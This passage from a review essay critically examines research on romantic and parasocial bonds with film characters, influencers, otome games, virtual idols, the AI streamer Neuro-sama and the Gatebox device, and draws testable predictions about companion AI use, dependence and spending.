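Most of this research measured bonds that resemble friendship. Nicole Liebers, a media researcher at the University of Würzburg, conducted two studies of romantic bonds. Petrova (2026) describes both in *People with unfulfilled romantic needs form stronger attachments to fictional characters*.

Liebers first surveyed 96 people as they left a German cinema after watching *Wonder Woman*, *Baywatch* or the fifth *Transformers* film. The viewers named the character who attracted them most and answered questions about what they had felt during the film. Single people reported more emotional love and a stronger wish to interact with the character than people in relationships, but not more physical attraction. Among people in relationships, those who had come with their partner reported less of both kinds of attraction than those who had come with someone else.

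The other study asked 358 people online about a character from any film they had recently seen, this time with questions about a lasting bond. Single people again reported stronger feelings, including physical attraction. Among people with partners, those less satisfied with their relationship felt more emotional love for the character, but satisfaction was not significantly related to physical attraction.

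Liebers's findings fit compensation better than the research on loneliness does, but they don't establish it. A woman unhappy with her husband may seek warmth from a character, or months of daydreaming about an ideal man may have made her husband look worse. People in happy relationships may also pay less attention to attractive alternatives, real or fictional, in which case single people's stronger feelings would reflect a lack of restraint more than an unmet need. People who watched with their partner reported weaker feelings, which fits this explanation, but they may only have been reluctant to admit to a crush with their partner nearby.

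Being single is also a crude measure of romantic need, because some people are happily single and others are lonely in a marriage. Liebers's online participants all had to name a character who attracted them, so the study compares the strength of crushes only among people who had one. It can't show whether single people are more likely to have such a crush.

There are two reasons to expect romance and friendship to differ. First, most people can have several friends, so a character can become another one without filling a gap, whereas romantic partners are usually exclusive, so lacking one is a more definite gap. Second, loneliness has many causes, including grief, a recent move or a family that doesn't listen, and a bond with a character would address few of them, while a crush provides at least some of the specific feelings that a person without a partner may miss.

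### Influencers, well-being and addictive use

Influencers are a little closer to companion AI than film characters are, because they speak to their followers every day and occasionally reply to one. *Parasocial Engagement With Social Media Influencers and Mental Health Outcomes* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) pooled 52 results from 17 studies, most about influencers and a few about celebrities. Stronger engagement was correlated with both more positive mental health outcomes (0.38, 95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.55) and more negative ones (0.24, 95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.38).

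Engagement correlated most strongly with well-being (0.42), followed by problematic or addictive social media use (0.33). Its correlation with psychological distress (0.17) was not statistically significant. A correlation of 0.33 is moderate by the usual standards in psychology, but differences in engagement would still account for only about 11% of the variation in problematic use.

Influencers may make some followers both happier and more addicted, but only five of the 17 studies contributed to both sets of results, so the happy followers and the compulsive ones may largely be different people. Fourteen of the studies were one-time surveys, so the influence could run the other way. Cheerful people may warm to influencers more readily, and people who can't put their phones down see more of them and have more chances to get attached. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire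 asks, which would raise the correlations with both good and bad outcomes.

The results also varied greatly between studies. Li and colleagues found the strongest association, 0.44, among adolescents, but that figure is based on only three results. All three appear to come from one Spanish study of children aged 8 to 16, which measured psychological discomfort, problematic use and imitation of dangerous behaviour. The figure is therefore not evidence that teenagers benefit more than adults.

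Li and colleagues planned to treat loneliness as one of their main outcomes, but none of the 17 studies they list reported it as an outcome, and two only adjusted for it statistically. The meta-analysis therefore can't show whether followers become less lonely. Better well-being doesn't show this either, since Stein and colleagues found that mood improved but loneliness didn't change. The most useful lesson for companion AI is that a user's satisfaction doesn't rule out excessive use.

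### What this predicts for companion AI

Loneliness alone is probably a poor way to identify which companion AI users are at risk. If it barely predicts who becomes attached, it is unlikely to predict which attachments become harmful. Even a correlation of 0.2 between loneliness and emotional dependence would leave 96% of the variation in dependence unexplained. A warning aimed only at lonely users would also miss people with busy social lives and hurtful families.

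This prediction is less likely to hold for companion AI than the earlier one about reminders that a companion isn't real, because a chatbot gives a lonely person the conversation that a fictional character can't. Loneliness could therefore predict attachment to chatbots better than it has predicted attachment to characters, and there are hints of this in the recent surveys on virtual idols and social media figures. The prediction would be wrong if loneliness measured before people started using a companion reliably identified those who later became dependent.

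Unmet romantic need may be a better predictor than loneliness, at least for users who treat the companion as a partner. Researchers should ask about the need directly, because relationship status would misclassify contented single people and unhappy spouses. If people are seeking emotional closeness, the companion's replies should strengthen the effect, because it can respond affectionately to what they have just told it. The prediction is weaker if having a partner merely restrains crushes, and much would then depend on whether users consider a chatbot romance cheating.

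A companion AI can comfort someone in the moment without making them less lonely in the long term. It may well relieve momentary loneliness more than a fictional character does, because the user has an actual conversation rather than a memory of a television programme. But Derrick and colleagues left open whether a surrogate such as a television programme satisfies the need to belong or only suppresses it. Gabriel and colleagues compare surrogates to chewing coca leaves to dull hunger and using caffeine in place of sleep. The comparison is less reassuring than they perhaps intended, since neither substance provides the food or sleep the body lacks.

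Gabriel and colleagues also note that people often respond to rejection by becoming more interested in others and more generous towards them. Feeling lonely can therefore lead people to seek company. A companion AI that relieves loneliness every evening might also reduce that motivation, though none of these experiments followed participants long enough to find out. The effect should be smaller for people who can't see friends anyway because of illness or distance, and for them the comfort may be almost entirely a gain.

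## Romance games

Unlike the characters in most of the research on loneliness, characters in dating simulations respond to their audience, though only in ways a writer has scripted. In these video games, the player courts one or more fictional characters, usually by choosing what to say from a short list. The versions for women are called otome games, from the Japanese for "maiden". Studies of their players offer some evidence on whether a romance with a character affects how people think about human partners or behave towards them.

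### How the games work

At certain points in the story, the player picks a reply or an action. Good choices win the character's affection and lead towards a happy ending. A player who makes a bad choice can reload the game. *What factors attract people to play romantic video games?* (Koike, Loughnan and colleagues, 2020) points out that the games include a way to win over every partner, and that the characters never have a bad day.

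*LovePlus*, a game by the Japanese company Konami for the handheld Nintendo DS, added voice and touch. Players could talk to a virtual girlfriend and use the console to stroke her hair or kiss her. Koike and colleagues report that players enjoyed hearing a real voice say their name, and that some preferred her to real women.

The otome game *Love and Deepspace* (2024), which has 3D characters and action scenes, attracted more than 50 million players in its first year, according to *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026). One player, Xiao, started it during a difficult period after graduating, when her family was pressing her to take the civil service exam. The game's heroine was also facing an exam and turned to one of the men for comfort, and Xiao did the same. In ISPR's *Chinese women finding heartthrobs in 3-D otome games* (2025), she told a reporter that she liked not having to face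 "the problems of real-life relationships".

Many of these games are free to start and make their money later. In Chinese otome games, players typically collect cards of the characters by completing daily and weekly tasks, then upgrade the cards to unlock text messages, phone calls and dates. *Mystic Messenger*, a phone game from 2016, imitates a messaging app. Its story unfolds in real time over eleven days, and a new chat opens every two to three hours. Players who miss a chat can unlock it with a currency they earn in the chats or buy with real money.

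Such rewards for returning don't work indefinitely. Gao, Guo and You (2025) interviewed 25 Chinese players for *Parasocial Interactions in Otome Games*. One player called daily log-ins "crucial for keeping our communication alive". But when the tasks became routine, players felt less close to the character, and heavy spending reminded some of them that he was a product. Twenty of the 25 had taken a break or switched games, often because the story had stalled or new chapters came too slowly.

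Romance games are more responsive than a silent character but less responsive than a chatbot. A game character reacts to the player's choice, but players can only choose lines the writer wrote, and everyone who picks the same line gets the same answer. Young adults interviewed for *The Real Her?* (2025) contrasted the fixed plots of otome games with the open-ended conversation of an AI partner, and many thought they might eventually prefer the AI. Wang, Pang and Hui (2025) consider a relationship with an AI reciprocal, as Banks does. For *My Dataset of Love*, they interviewed 23 people, including 12 in relationships with an AI and six experienced players of romance games.

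Players may still experience a scripted character as responsive, however. Zhao and Bowman (2026), in *He will always love me*, analysed 293 written answers from Chinese otome players and found that the dominant theme was authentic romance. Players often described their game boyfriends as emotionally responsive partners who gave them support and affection. If a script can give that impression, findings about these games may apply to companion AI more than the technical difference between them suggests. But the players may have meant only that the character has an attentive personality, which could also be true of the hero of a novel.

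### Why people want to play

Koike and colleagues ran two surveys of students at Doshisha University in Kyoto to find out what makes these games attractive, but didn't have the students play any. In the first, 43 students watched a short video about *LovePlus* and rated how much they wanted to play it and how important voice and touch were in such games. The women had to answer as if they were male players, so their answers are hard to interpret. The second, of 281 students, avoided this problem by showing men and women advertisements for different games.

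On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated the importance of voice in romance games at 5.6 in the first survey and 5.0 in the second, and touch at 4.2 and 4.1. Koike and colleagues conclude that both matter, but in the first survey they compared the ratings with a midpoint of 3.5, when the midpoint of the scale is 4. The ratings for touch are therefore roughly neutral, and only those for voice are clearly above the midpoint. The students in the larger survey rated touch much more important in real relationships (5.9), so perhaps tapping a screen seemed a poor imitation. Experienced players may feel differently about touch. Gao and colleagues found that a minority of their interviewees missed physical contact, and they argue that its absence hurts more as players become more attached.

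In the second survey, Koike and colleagues also asked students what benefits they thought romance games might have. Some items concerned mood, such as feeling happy or less stressed, and others skills, such as gaining confidence or learning something useful for real romance. Students who expected better moods were keener to play (a correlation of 0.37), as were those who expected to gain skills (0.28). When the researchers tested both expectations together with loneliness and the ratings for voice and touch, the five factors explained about 22% of the variation in the wish to play, but only expected mood and the importance of voice were significant predictors.

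The paper's summary nevertheless presents the wish to develop social skills as an independent motive, which the analysis doesn't support. The students rated the idea that the games build social skills at an average of only 2.9 out of 7, so most of them seem to have doubted it. Their interest in playing was also low, averaging 24 on a scale up to 100. The survey is better evidence about what might tempt a typical student to try a romance game than about why devoted players keep playing.

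Loneliness was only weakly correlated with the wish to play. The correlation was 0.15 in the first survey, which was not statistically significant, and 0.13 in the second, where loneliness explained less than 2% of the variation. Loneliness is also weakly linked to attachment to other media figures. The first survey found no link between the wish to play and self-esteem or life satisfaction, but its 43 participants were too few to rule out a modest one.

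### Feeling that a virtual romance is real

In a later paper, *Virtually in love* (2023), three of the same researchers, Koike, Loughnan and Stanton, recruited samples of 61, 104 and 78 heterosexual women who had not played the study's game before. Each woman completed the first two episodes of a phone game, which took about 35 minutes in the first two studies. The first sample played *Castaway*, about a journalist stranded on an island, and had to pursue a man called Clyde. The other two played *Choices: Stories You Play*, set at a university, and pursued Chris.

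After playing, the women rated how human-like the character seemed, for example whether he could understand how others feel. They also rated how authentic the relationship felt, including whether he had cared for them, and how much they would want to be with him if he were real. They reported their mood before and after the game.

Koike, Loughnan and Stanton proposed that seeing the character as human-like makes the relationship feel authentic, and that this feeling makes players want a real relationship with him and improves their mood. The results fit this pattern in all three samples. In the combined data from all 243 women, human-likeness was linked to authenticity (0.43), and authenticity was linked to wanting a relationship with him if he were real (0.52) and to a more favourable change in positive mood (0.34). Neither human-likeness nor authenticity predicted a change in negative mood.

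On average, the women's positive mood was slightly lower after playing than before in all three samples, by 0.26, 0.13 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Women who found the relationship authentic did better than those who didn't, but this comparison doesn't show whether playing helps on average.

Negative mood fell as well, by 0.29, 0.36 and 0.15 points. Perhaps the games calmed the women, leaving them less excited and less stressed. Or the women may have arrived a little nervous and keen, as people often do for an experiment, and settled down over the next half hour. A control group that played a puzzle game could have helped distinguish these explanations, but the studies had none.

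How human-like a woman found Clyde or Chris had almost no overall correlation with her change in positive mood (0.03, 0.07 and −0.03). A link to better mood appears only through authenticity, and a weak opposing tendency cancels it out. These results give a company no reason to expect that making its characters more human-like would make players happier.

The order of events is also uncertain, because the women rated human-likeness and authenticity at the same time. Someone who enjoyed the flirtation may afterwards overrate how well Chris understands people. When Koike, Loughnan and Stanton reversed the order of the two ratings in their analysis, it explained the changes in positive mood less well but still worked for the wish to be with him. This statistical comparison can't establish causation. The researchers recommend experiments that vary how human-like the character is, which is also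 possible with chatbots.

### Meeting a man after the game

The third sample, 78 single women, provides the most direct test of spillover into behaviour. After playing, each woman talked for about five minutes to an attractive man who was secretly working with the researchers and asked about her ideal holiday. Two people who didn't know the hypotheses watched the videos and rated how flirtatious, happy and relaxed she was. Koike, Loughnan and Stanton combined these ratings into a single flirtatiousness score. They expected women who had felt a more authentic bond with Chris to flirt more, because those women would be in a better mood and more interested in romance.

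The study found no link between how the woman behaved towards the man and how human-like Chris had seemed, how authentic the relationship had felt, how much she wanted Chris, or how her mood had changed.

The paper found no evidence that romance games make people more romantic, but it could hardly have found any because every woman in the study had played. If the game had made all of them equally shy or equally bold, the results would have looked the same. The study can only show whether women who bonded more with Chris behaved differently from those who bonded less, and it had limited power to do even that. By the paper's calculation, the sample gave a 67% chance of detecting the kind of indirect effect found in the earlier studies. The two raters also agreed only moderately about who was flirting, and a laboratory chat about holidays doesn't invite much flirting.

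So this is weak evidence against a strong, immediate effect, and very little evidence about smaller or slower ones. Koike, Loughnan and Stanton suggest that more realistic characters might have more influence, since theirs were mostly still, cartoon-like drawings. This is worth testing with a talking 3D character, but time may matter more than realism, because a woman who has known a character for half an hour has had little chance to compare him with the men she meets.

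### Loneliness, social anxiety and spending among regular players

In *Yearning for Love*, Buhleier, Engelstätter and Tafreschi (2025) surveyed 402 women, recruited through online fan communities, who had played *Mystic Messenger* within the past six months. The women had been playing for about two years on average. The researchers expected that women who longed for a partner would love the characters more.

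The correlation between romantic loneliness and love for a character was −0.048, which is not statistically significant. This is more accurately read as no relationship than as the "weak negative relationship" described in the paper's summary, which takes it as a sign that these bonds complement a love life. Single players were much lonelier than those with partners, but the two groups loved their characters almost equally, scoring 5.21 and 5.23 out of 7. Liebers had found stronger feelings among single people in her surveys about film characters.

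One possible reason for the disagreement is that Buhleier and colleagues surveyed only current fans. If lonely women are more likely to take up the game, or less likely to give it up, a survey of fans would not show it. Nearly all the respondents also already loved a character, so there was less room for loneliness to make a difference. Still, the result counts against the idea that longing for a partner explains the strongest attachments among current players.

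The results on spending were mixed. About 70% of the players had spent money on the game. Those who loved their character more were no more likely to have paid (0.064), and the romantically lonely were slightly less likely (−0.133). Among those who did pay, women who had spent $150 or more felt stronger love than those who had spent between $5 and $150, and women who had spent less than $5 were less lonely than those who had spent $50 to $150. Attachment may therefore drive spending in a small group even though it doesn't predict who pays. Spread over about two years, these sums would not have ruined many people, but an average for all players would be a poor way to find the few who spend too much.

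A Chinese survey suggests that friendly and romantic bonds with game characters may have different causes. In *Finding love in online games*, Gong and Huang (2023) questioned 615 single women under 30 who played otome games. Those who saw more of other people in real life had a stronger general sense of contact with the characters but weaker romantic feelings for them. This fits the earlier evidence that friendly bonds with characters extend an ordinary social life, whereas romantic ones may have more to do with something missing from it. The result would also fit displacement, since a woman absorbed in a romance with a character might go out less. Women who had more contact with others online reported stronger romantic feelings, so the women with stronger feelings weren't simply cut off from everyone.

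Social anxiety was related to the general sense of contact, which was in turn related to romantic feelings. The title of Hedrih (2024), *Social anxiety makes young women more prone to establishing in-game romantic relationships*, presents this link as causal, though the article explains that the study can't show cause and effect. Stronger romantic feelings also went with a greater intention to spend money. This doesn't necessarily contradict the *Mystic Messenger* result, because intending to buy something is different from having bought it.

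### Romantic beliefs and the players' objections

Critics of otome games worry more about what players come to expect of men than about immediate effects on behaviour. Song and Fox's *Playing for Love in a Romantic Video Game* (2016), an early study of this question, examined Chinese women's identification with their avatars, their bonds with the characters and their romantic beliefs. Gao and colleagues cite it for the view that romances in games may indirectly encourage idealised beliefs about love.

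A later study of 636 otome players caused a public argument. RADII's *Scientists Against Dating Sims Becomes Public Controversy* reports that the researchers, led by Sun Yuannan and Wu Yue, found that players with more intense virtual relationships had more unrealistic hopes for real romance. They also linked lower self-esteem to a tendency to have such relationships. RADII gives no effect sizes, so its readers can't tell how much higher the most attached players' hopes were. It's also unclear whether the virtual relationships raise these hopes, since people who already believe in perfect love may enjoy the games more.

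The popular science channel Guoke used the study in an article whose title announced the death of young people's love. Many women on the social media platform Xiaohongshu were angry and asked why Guoke was worried about them but said so little about dating games for men, which feature schoolgirls with unrealistic bodies. One player wrote that the games had made her "less likely to fall for the superficial ploys" of real men. Gao and colleagues also report an objection by Lei and others, who argue that research on idealised beliefs treats female players as though marriage and childbearing were what mattered about them.

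The complaint about double standards is fair, but it doesn't show that the finding is wrong, since games for men could have the same effect. The player's remark about ploys raises a harder problem, because high expectations could harm a woman by leading her to reject partners who would have made her happy, or help her by leading her to reject men who would have treated her badly. Players told Gao and colleagues that the scripts deal with issues such as shame about menstruation and a woman's freedom to decide whom she marries. A woman who comes to expect respect on such matters might well score as more demanding, and it would be odd to call that damage. Other scholars whom Gao and colleagues cite find the stories more conventional, with heroines who wait for men to rescue them, and players could learn both lessons from the same game.

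Players mostly describe the influence as small and welcome. Of the 25 women whom Gao and colleagues interviewed, 19 said their game romances had a positive but limited influence on their dating, and six reported no significant influence. One had become less afraid of love. But the researchers chose people who had posted popular material about otome games, whom we would expect to speak well of them. Also, 23 of the 25 were single at the time, so few were comparing a character with a current partner. Dong (2023) writes in *Emotional Utopia or Distortion in Spouse Selection* that some players develop idealised expectations and compare real men with the characters without realising it, and interviews are not a good way to detect such unconscious comparisons.

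### Spillover from companion AI

A single short session with a companion AI will probably not change how most people treat others later that day. The study with the male stranger is weak evidence for this, and there is no obvious reason a first conversation with a chatbot would have a much greater effect. A fairly simple experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to a romantic or a neutral chat and comparing how they behave with a stranger afterwards. A clear difference between the groups would overturn the prediction.

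The research on games doesn't show what happens after months of conversation with a companion that adapts to its user. One reason is that players pick lines someone else wrote, while a companion's user has to put feelings into words. This could be useful practice for shy people, including the students who hoped to gain social skills. It could also teach habits that work only with a partner who is never tired or bored. A companion closely adapted to its user might also make human partners seem more disappointing.

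A scripted romance also runs out of new story. Most of the players Gao and colleagues studied had taken breaks when the story stalled, which left time for other things, though some women spent it on another game. A companion AI can always produce another message, so if displacement depends on the hours spent, it should be a greater risk with companion AI than with romance games. Evidence from games would then tend to underestimate that risk.

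*The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 30 people in long relationships with an AI, all from a Chinese-language community devoted to such romances, and found positive, neutral and negative effects on their lives. The researchers argue that the AI intensifies whatever emotional state the user is already in. This remains a hypothesis, because they didn't interview people who had given up on their AI partners or assign anyone to have a relationship or go without one. If it is right, a trial could find no average change in how users get on with other people, even though some had grown more confident and others more withdrawn.

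## Virtual idols and their fans

Hatsune Miku, the most famous virtual idol, has no human performer behind her. She sings songs that her fans write but does not respond to them. VTubers, short for virtual YouTubers, are animated characters whom human performers play live, and they can respond to viewers' messages. Research on virtual idols' audiences covers the company of other fans and the chance to pay for a performer's attention, both of which romance games mostly lack.

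### Hatsune Miku, a character with many authors

In August 2007 the Japanese company Crypton Future Media released Hatsune Miku, a program that sings whatever melody and lyrics its user enters, in a voice built from recordings of the actress Saki Fujita. The box showed Miku as a 16-year-old girl with long turquoise pigtails. Fans wrote songs for her, and Crypton's licence lets them reuse her design for non-commercial work. *Entertainers Between Real and Virtual* (Yin, Shen and Xiao, 2025) cites a study by Guga, who found that Miku's lack of a single identity encouraged people to shape her together.

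At concerts, Miku appears as a projection on glass screens while a live band accompanies her pre-recorded voice. Her touring show, Miku Expo, started in Jakarta in 2014 and had been performed 119 times by 2026. Audience members hear songs by other fans but get no reply from Miku, because her words are the same for every audience.

Miku is no more responsive than the heroine of a novel, but her fans have far more say in who she is. Even Akihiko Kondo, who held a wedding with her, loves a character that thousands of other people write for. An AI companion is closer to the opposite, because it responds to a single user and adapts to that person.

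### VTubers, live chat and paid messages

A VTuber's avatar copies a performer's expressions and movements, and viewers hear the performer's voice. Kizuna Ai made the format popular from late 2016, and agencies such as Hololive and Nijisanji now recruit performers and promote their characters. In Giles's scheme, a VTuber is both an actual person and a character that the person plays.

Yin and colleagues interviewed 21 regular VTuber viewers, who watched an average of about nine hours a week. The performer mattered most for intimacy and authenticity, while the character offered escapism and a sense of continuity beyond the stream. Part of the bond is therefore with a human being, which limits what we can infer about companion AI from VTubers. Earlier research summarised in *Can't believe I'm crying over an anime girl* (2025) found that VTubers and human streamers prompted similar levels of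 parasocial interaction, even though viewers could see VTubers as less human-like. A Chinese study from the pandemic linked stronger attachment to VTubers with better stress relief.

Viewers talk to a VTuber by typing in a live chat. Researchers call the comments from a very large audience a "waterfall of text", a term that Ochiai and Niiyama (2026) examine in *「テキストの滝」の諸相*. On YouTube, a viewer who wants to stand out can buy a Superchat, a highlighted message that usually costs between $1 and $500 and stays on screen longer the more the viewer pays. Fans can also pay for a monthly membership, which highlights their name and gives them exclusive emojis and streams.

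Zhao, Diep and colleagues (2025), in *Who Reaps All the Superchats?*, analysed more than a million hours of streams by 1,923 VTubers from 2017 to July 2023. Of the 6.75 million viewers who had written in a chat, about 8% had ever sent a Superchat, 13% had bought a membership, and more than 80% had spent nothing. Most Superchats cost between $1 and $10, but a small group of fans provided a large share of the money. The most loyal viewers paid about as much per message as other senders but sent messages far more often. YouTube's limit of $2,000 a week would let someone spend over $100,000 a year.

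Superchats tended to arrive in bursts. Viewers sent them as greetings, after funny or touching moments, and during arguments when they wanted others to notice their opinion. Zhao and colleagues infer that many were impulse purchases, encouraged partly by what other viewers were doing. That is plausible, but the researchers had only chat records and didn't ask viewers why they paid. The records also don't include incomes, so they don't show whether fans were spending more than they could afford.

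### Neuro-sama, an AI streamer

Neuro-sama is a VTuber with no human performer. A language model generates most of what it says, which makes its audience the closest link between virtual idols and companion AI. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 334 fans, interviewed 12 and compared Neuro-sama's chat logs with those of two human VTubers.

In the survey, 72% of respondents described Neuro-sama as a technical project by excellent developers, but 70% also considered it a virtual friend and 69% an "electronic daughter" in need of care. This supports the prediction, drawn from research on fictophilia, that knowing a companion isn't real will not prevent attachment, in this case to a figure that replies. However, Ye and colleagues recruited mainly through fan groups and offered plush toys as prizes, so these percentages are weak evidence about casual viewers.

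Of the fans surveyed, 42% had paid, most often to express affection or support the developer. But in about 21 hours of streams, 85% of the paid messages to Neuro-sama were questions, commands or suggestions meant to direct the show. More than half of those to the human VTubers were reactions to something the performer had already said or done. Ye and colleagues conclude that fans of an AI streamer pay to influence what it does next. This may be right, but the study compared only one AI with two humans, so the difference could also come from the streamers' styles or audiences.

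Neuro-sama's viewers wrote about 550,000 messages during those 21 hours, or more than seven a second, and only 838 of them were paid. So a fan who wants a reply has an obvious reason to pay for one.

Fans can also form a community around an AI, at least when they all watch the same one. Neuro-sama's fans call themselves "the Swarm", after a story in which the AI proposed taking over the world with drones, and 34% named this as the community's most important meme. One fan became a firm member after a controversial birthday stream for a second AI character, Evil Neuro, which many viewers felt had received less than its fair share.

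### What ordinary fandom costs

In Japan, supporting a favourite performer or character is called oshikatsu. In October 2025, the human resources company Mynavi surveyed 20,165 full-time employees in their twenties to fifties about it. *Young People See Oshikatsu Fandom as Way to Enrich Personal Life* reports that just under 30% took part in oshikatsu, including 49.2% of those in their twenties. Supporters spent an average of ¥13,305 a month, or roughly $90. Those in their thirties spent the most, at ¥14,692.

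These figures cover all favourites, including athletes, pop stars and railway lines, so they don't show how much fans of virtual idols spend. They also leave out students and people without full-time work, for whom ¥13,305 may be a lot of money. For most employees it is an ordinary amount to spend on a hobby. 79.4% of supporters said oshikatsu enriched their personal lives.

Fans spend an average of 37.4% of their disposable income on their favourites, according to a 2024 report by the advertising company Hakuhodo, cited by the psychiatrist Toru Kumashiro (2025) in *推しによるナルシシズム充足の現代的な意義と課題*. This figure is more alarming, but if those fans spent about as much as Mynavi's, their disposable income would be only around ¥36,000 a month, so they were probably thinking of the money they have left for fun rather than their take-home pay.

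Kusunose (2025), in the student thesis *推し活における消費活動の分析と個人への影響に関する研究*, surveyed 109 people aged 19 to 30. About 95% of those with a favourite spent money on supporting them. Kusunose concluded that wanting to be physically close to the favourite motivates spending, and that sellers already use schemes that turn stronger feelings into larger purchases. The survey is small, but its description of these schemes fits Superchats well, since a longer highlight costs more.

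### Well-being, dependence and other fans

Fans generally say that their hobby is good for them. Harada, Komatsu and colleagues (2023) surveyed 172 people for *「推し」活動が人の健康に及ぼす影響*, and about three quarters said they had felt healthier and more accepting of themselves since they began supporting a favourite. However, people who had felt worse and given up would be less likely to answer such a survey, and the study did not compare fans with people who had no favourite.

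Shiga and Yoshigi (2026), in *現代に潜む推し活依存*, screened 277 Japanese university students for dependence, using eight yes-or-no questions adapted from a test for internet addiction. Seventy-two students (26%) answered yes to at least five, which the researchers treated as suspected dependence. This group spent more time on their favourites than the other students, but not significantly more money. Studies therefore need to measure time and money separately, since someone can spend whole evenings watching free videos.

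The 26% figure is probably much too high as an estimate of how many students come to harm. Shiga and Yoshigi define dependence as excessive activity that continues despite harm to daily life, yet more than half of the students said none of the listed negative effects applied to them. The students with suspected dependence were lonelier than the others, but only by about 0.3 standard deviations. That difference explains less than 2% of the variation in who crossed the threshold, which fits the prediction that loneliness alone is a poor way to identify users at risk.

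Contact with other fans may be part of the benefit. Honma, Yokoyama and colleagues (2025), in *「推し」の形成プロセスおよび決定要因のモデル化に関する検討*, surveyed 579 people with a favourite and tested separate statistical models for real and fictional favourites. Among fans of fictional favourites, increased contact with fellow fans, friends and people on social media was directly linked to greater well-being. Among fans of real people, a combined measure of money trouble, lost sleep and declining stamina was linked to poorer health and well-being.

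The researchers present the links as a sequence in which fan activities come first and well-being follows. But they surveyed everyone only once, and happier people may find it easier to make friends in a fan community. The survey also measured contact with fellow fans and other friends together, so it can't show that fandom itself provides the support.

### The Celebrity Attitude Scale

Much of the research on excessive fandom uses the Celebrity Attitude Scale, a questionnaire in which people rate 23 statements about a favourite celebrity from 1 to 5. The scale has three levels. At the entertainment-social level, fans enjoy following the celebrity's news and talking about it with others. The intense-personal level covers stronger feelings, such as considering the celebrity a soulmate. The borderline-pathological level includes willingness to do something illegal if the celebrity asked.

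Early studies linked the entertainment-social level to extraversion, the intense-personal level to neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), and the borderline-pathological level to psychoticism, a trait that includes impulsiveness and hostility. *When fandom becomes a problem* (Zsila, McCutcheon and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures from 755 Hungarian adults with a favourite celebrity. The study used a short version of the scale that merges the two higher levels. Scores on this merged level correlated with psychological distress (0.39), problematic internet use (0.41) and a less clear sense of self (0.48). Entertainment-social scores correlated more weakly with the same three measures (0.17, 0.22 and 0.14).

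Researchers often treat the levels of celebrity worship as stages. According to the absorption-addiction model, people with a weak sense of identity become absorbed in a celebrity, then need more and more involvement to get the same satisfaction. *Vulnerable Narcissism and Celebrity Worship* describes this progression as an assumption of the model. Finding people at each level doesn't show that anyone moved from one to the next. Someone in distress might start with intense feelings and never pass through a sociable stage.

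The questionnaire has other weaknesses. The borderline-pathological level is measured by only four statements, and in *Social anxiety and celebrity worship* its reliability was 0.67, compared with 0.86 or more for the other two levels. *Prevalence of celebrity worship* notes that studies have grouped the statements differently and that the full scale has no cut-off for excessive admiration. Zsila and colleagues add that the word "worship" suggests excess even when the interest is mild.

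The researchers developed a separate scale of eight questions based on behavioural addictions, covering problems such as failed attempts to cut down and conflicts with other people. About 4% of the fans, or 1.4% of Hungarian adults, reached its cut-off. The strength of a fan's parasocial relationship was only weakly correlated with these problems (0.18), and the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for distress, internet use and other factors. This is good evidence that attachment and dependence are different. But it may not apply to virtual idols, because participants had to choose a real famous person, which rules out Miku. None of the eight questions mentions money, so the scale could also miss a fan whose only problem is debt.

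### Paid attention and private companions

The evidence on virtual idols suggests that selling signs of attention will lead some users of companion AI to overspend. Fans want a response from a figure they love whether it is a human or a cartoon, and Neuro-sama's fans already pay for responses from an AI. Probably most users would spend little or nothing and a few would spend a great deal through many small payments.

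Unlike a VTuber's attention, a companion AI's isn't naturally scarce. A VTuber can't answer seven messages a second, but a companion can reply to every user. A company that wants to sell its attention therefore has to restrict it first, perhaps by limiting free messages or charging for affectionate photos. Companion users also have no audience to impress and don't see other people's payments. This removes some of the pressure behind bursts of Superchats, but it also means nobody else sees how much a user is spending.

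The prediction would be wrong if users randomly assigned to a companion that sells extra attention were no more likely to spend more than they could afford, or to regret their spending, than users assigned to one that charges a flat fee. Existing research shows that fans pay for attention and that a few pay much more than the rest, but it hasn't established how many overspend.

The second prediction is that companion AI users will often lack the support that fans give one another. A Miku fan can discuss her with anyone who knows her songs, and Neuro-sama's fans, the Swarm, share the same jokes and quarrels. Conversations with a companion are usually private, so friends can listen to the user's stories but have none of their own to share. The problem is privacy rather than AI, since the Swarm formed a community around an AI that replies to them.

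Some companion users find each other online, as in the Chinese-language community that Pang and colleagues studied. If fellow users provide the same protection as fellow fans, people who join such groups should become less dependent or less distressed than similar people who don't. Groups could also do harm by treating heavy use as normal, much as a burst of Superchats may encourage the next viewer to pay. Researchers could test this by inviting a random half of new users to a group and following everyone for several months.

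## Gatebox, the virtual wife device

Gatebox is a Japanese device that projects a small animated character inside a transparent capsule. Between March 2018 and March 2020, one of its characters was Hatsune Miku, who could answer her owner in simple phrases. Gatebox is probably the best-known virtual-spouse product, meaning a device or program sold as a live-in partner in the form of a character. Most of the public evidence about living with one comes from interviews with one owner, Akihiko Kondo.

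### What the company sold

Minori Takechi, chief executive of the company that makes Gatebox, got the idea around 2014, when home robots and smart speakers were arriving. In Digital Trends' *Who is Hikari-chan?*, Takechi says the aim was to create "something I could love" and compares buying a Gatebox to choosing a spouse, since people don't marry just for convenience. The company's own character, Hikari Azuma, is a 20-year-old woman who likes fried eggs.

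The device used a camera and microphones to detect its owner, so Hikari could smile or greet him when he came home. It also gave the weather forecast and controlled the lights. Owners could text Hikari while they were out, and the system also sent messages first, asking where the owner was or encouraging him at work. Gatebox therefore had simple versions of two companion AI features, replying to users and contacting them first, years before chatbots could hold a long conversation.

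The first model cost ¥321,840, or about $2,800, according to SoraNews24's *Live with a 3-D virtual servant inside your home with Gatebox* (2016). The company made 300 and sold them within a month, then received about 1,000 orders for another 39, according to *Pre-Orders Start for Latest Gatebox 'Virtual Home Robot'* (2018) from LINE, the messaging company that owned Gatebox by then. LINE priced the second model at ¥150,000 plus ¥1,500 a month.

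The company aimed its launch advertisement at men who lived alone. In it, as Fortune (2016) describes, Hikari texts a young man during the day to "Come home early", and at bedtime he tells her how good it feels to have someone waiting for him. The advertisement doesn't show who bought the device or what happened to them. The announcements from LINE and Gatebox and the interviews with Takechi and Kondo report no user study or trial, so they can't show whether owners were lonely to begin with or became less lonely.

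### The marriage certificates

In November 2017 the company began registering marriages between people and characters. Applicants could print out a form (Sherman, 2017, *Virtual Home Robot Developer Lets You Marry 2D Characters on Paper*). A year later Kondo told AFP, in an interview published by Rappler, that the company had issued more than 3,700 marriage certificates. They had no legal force.

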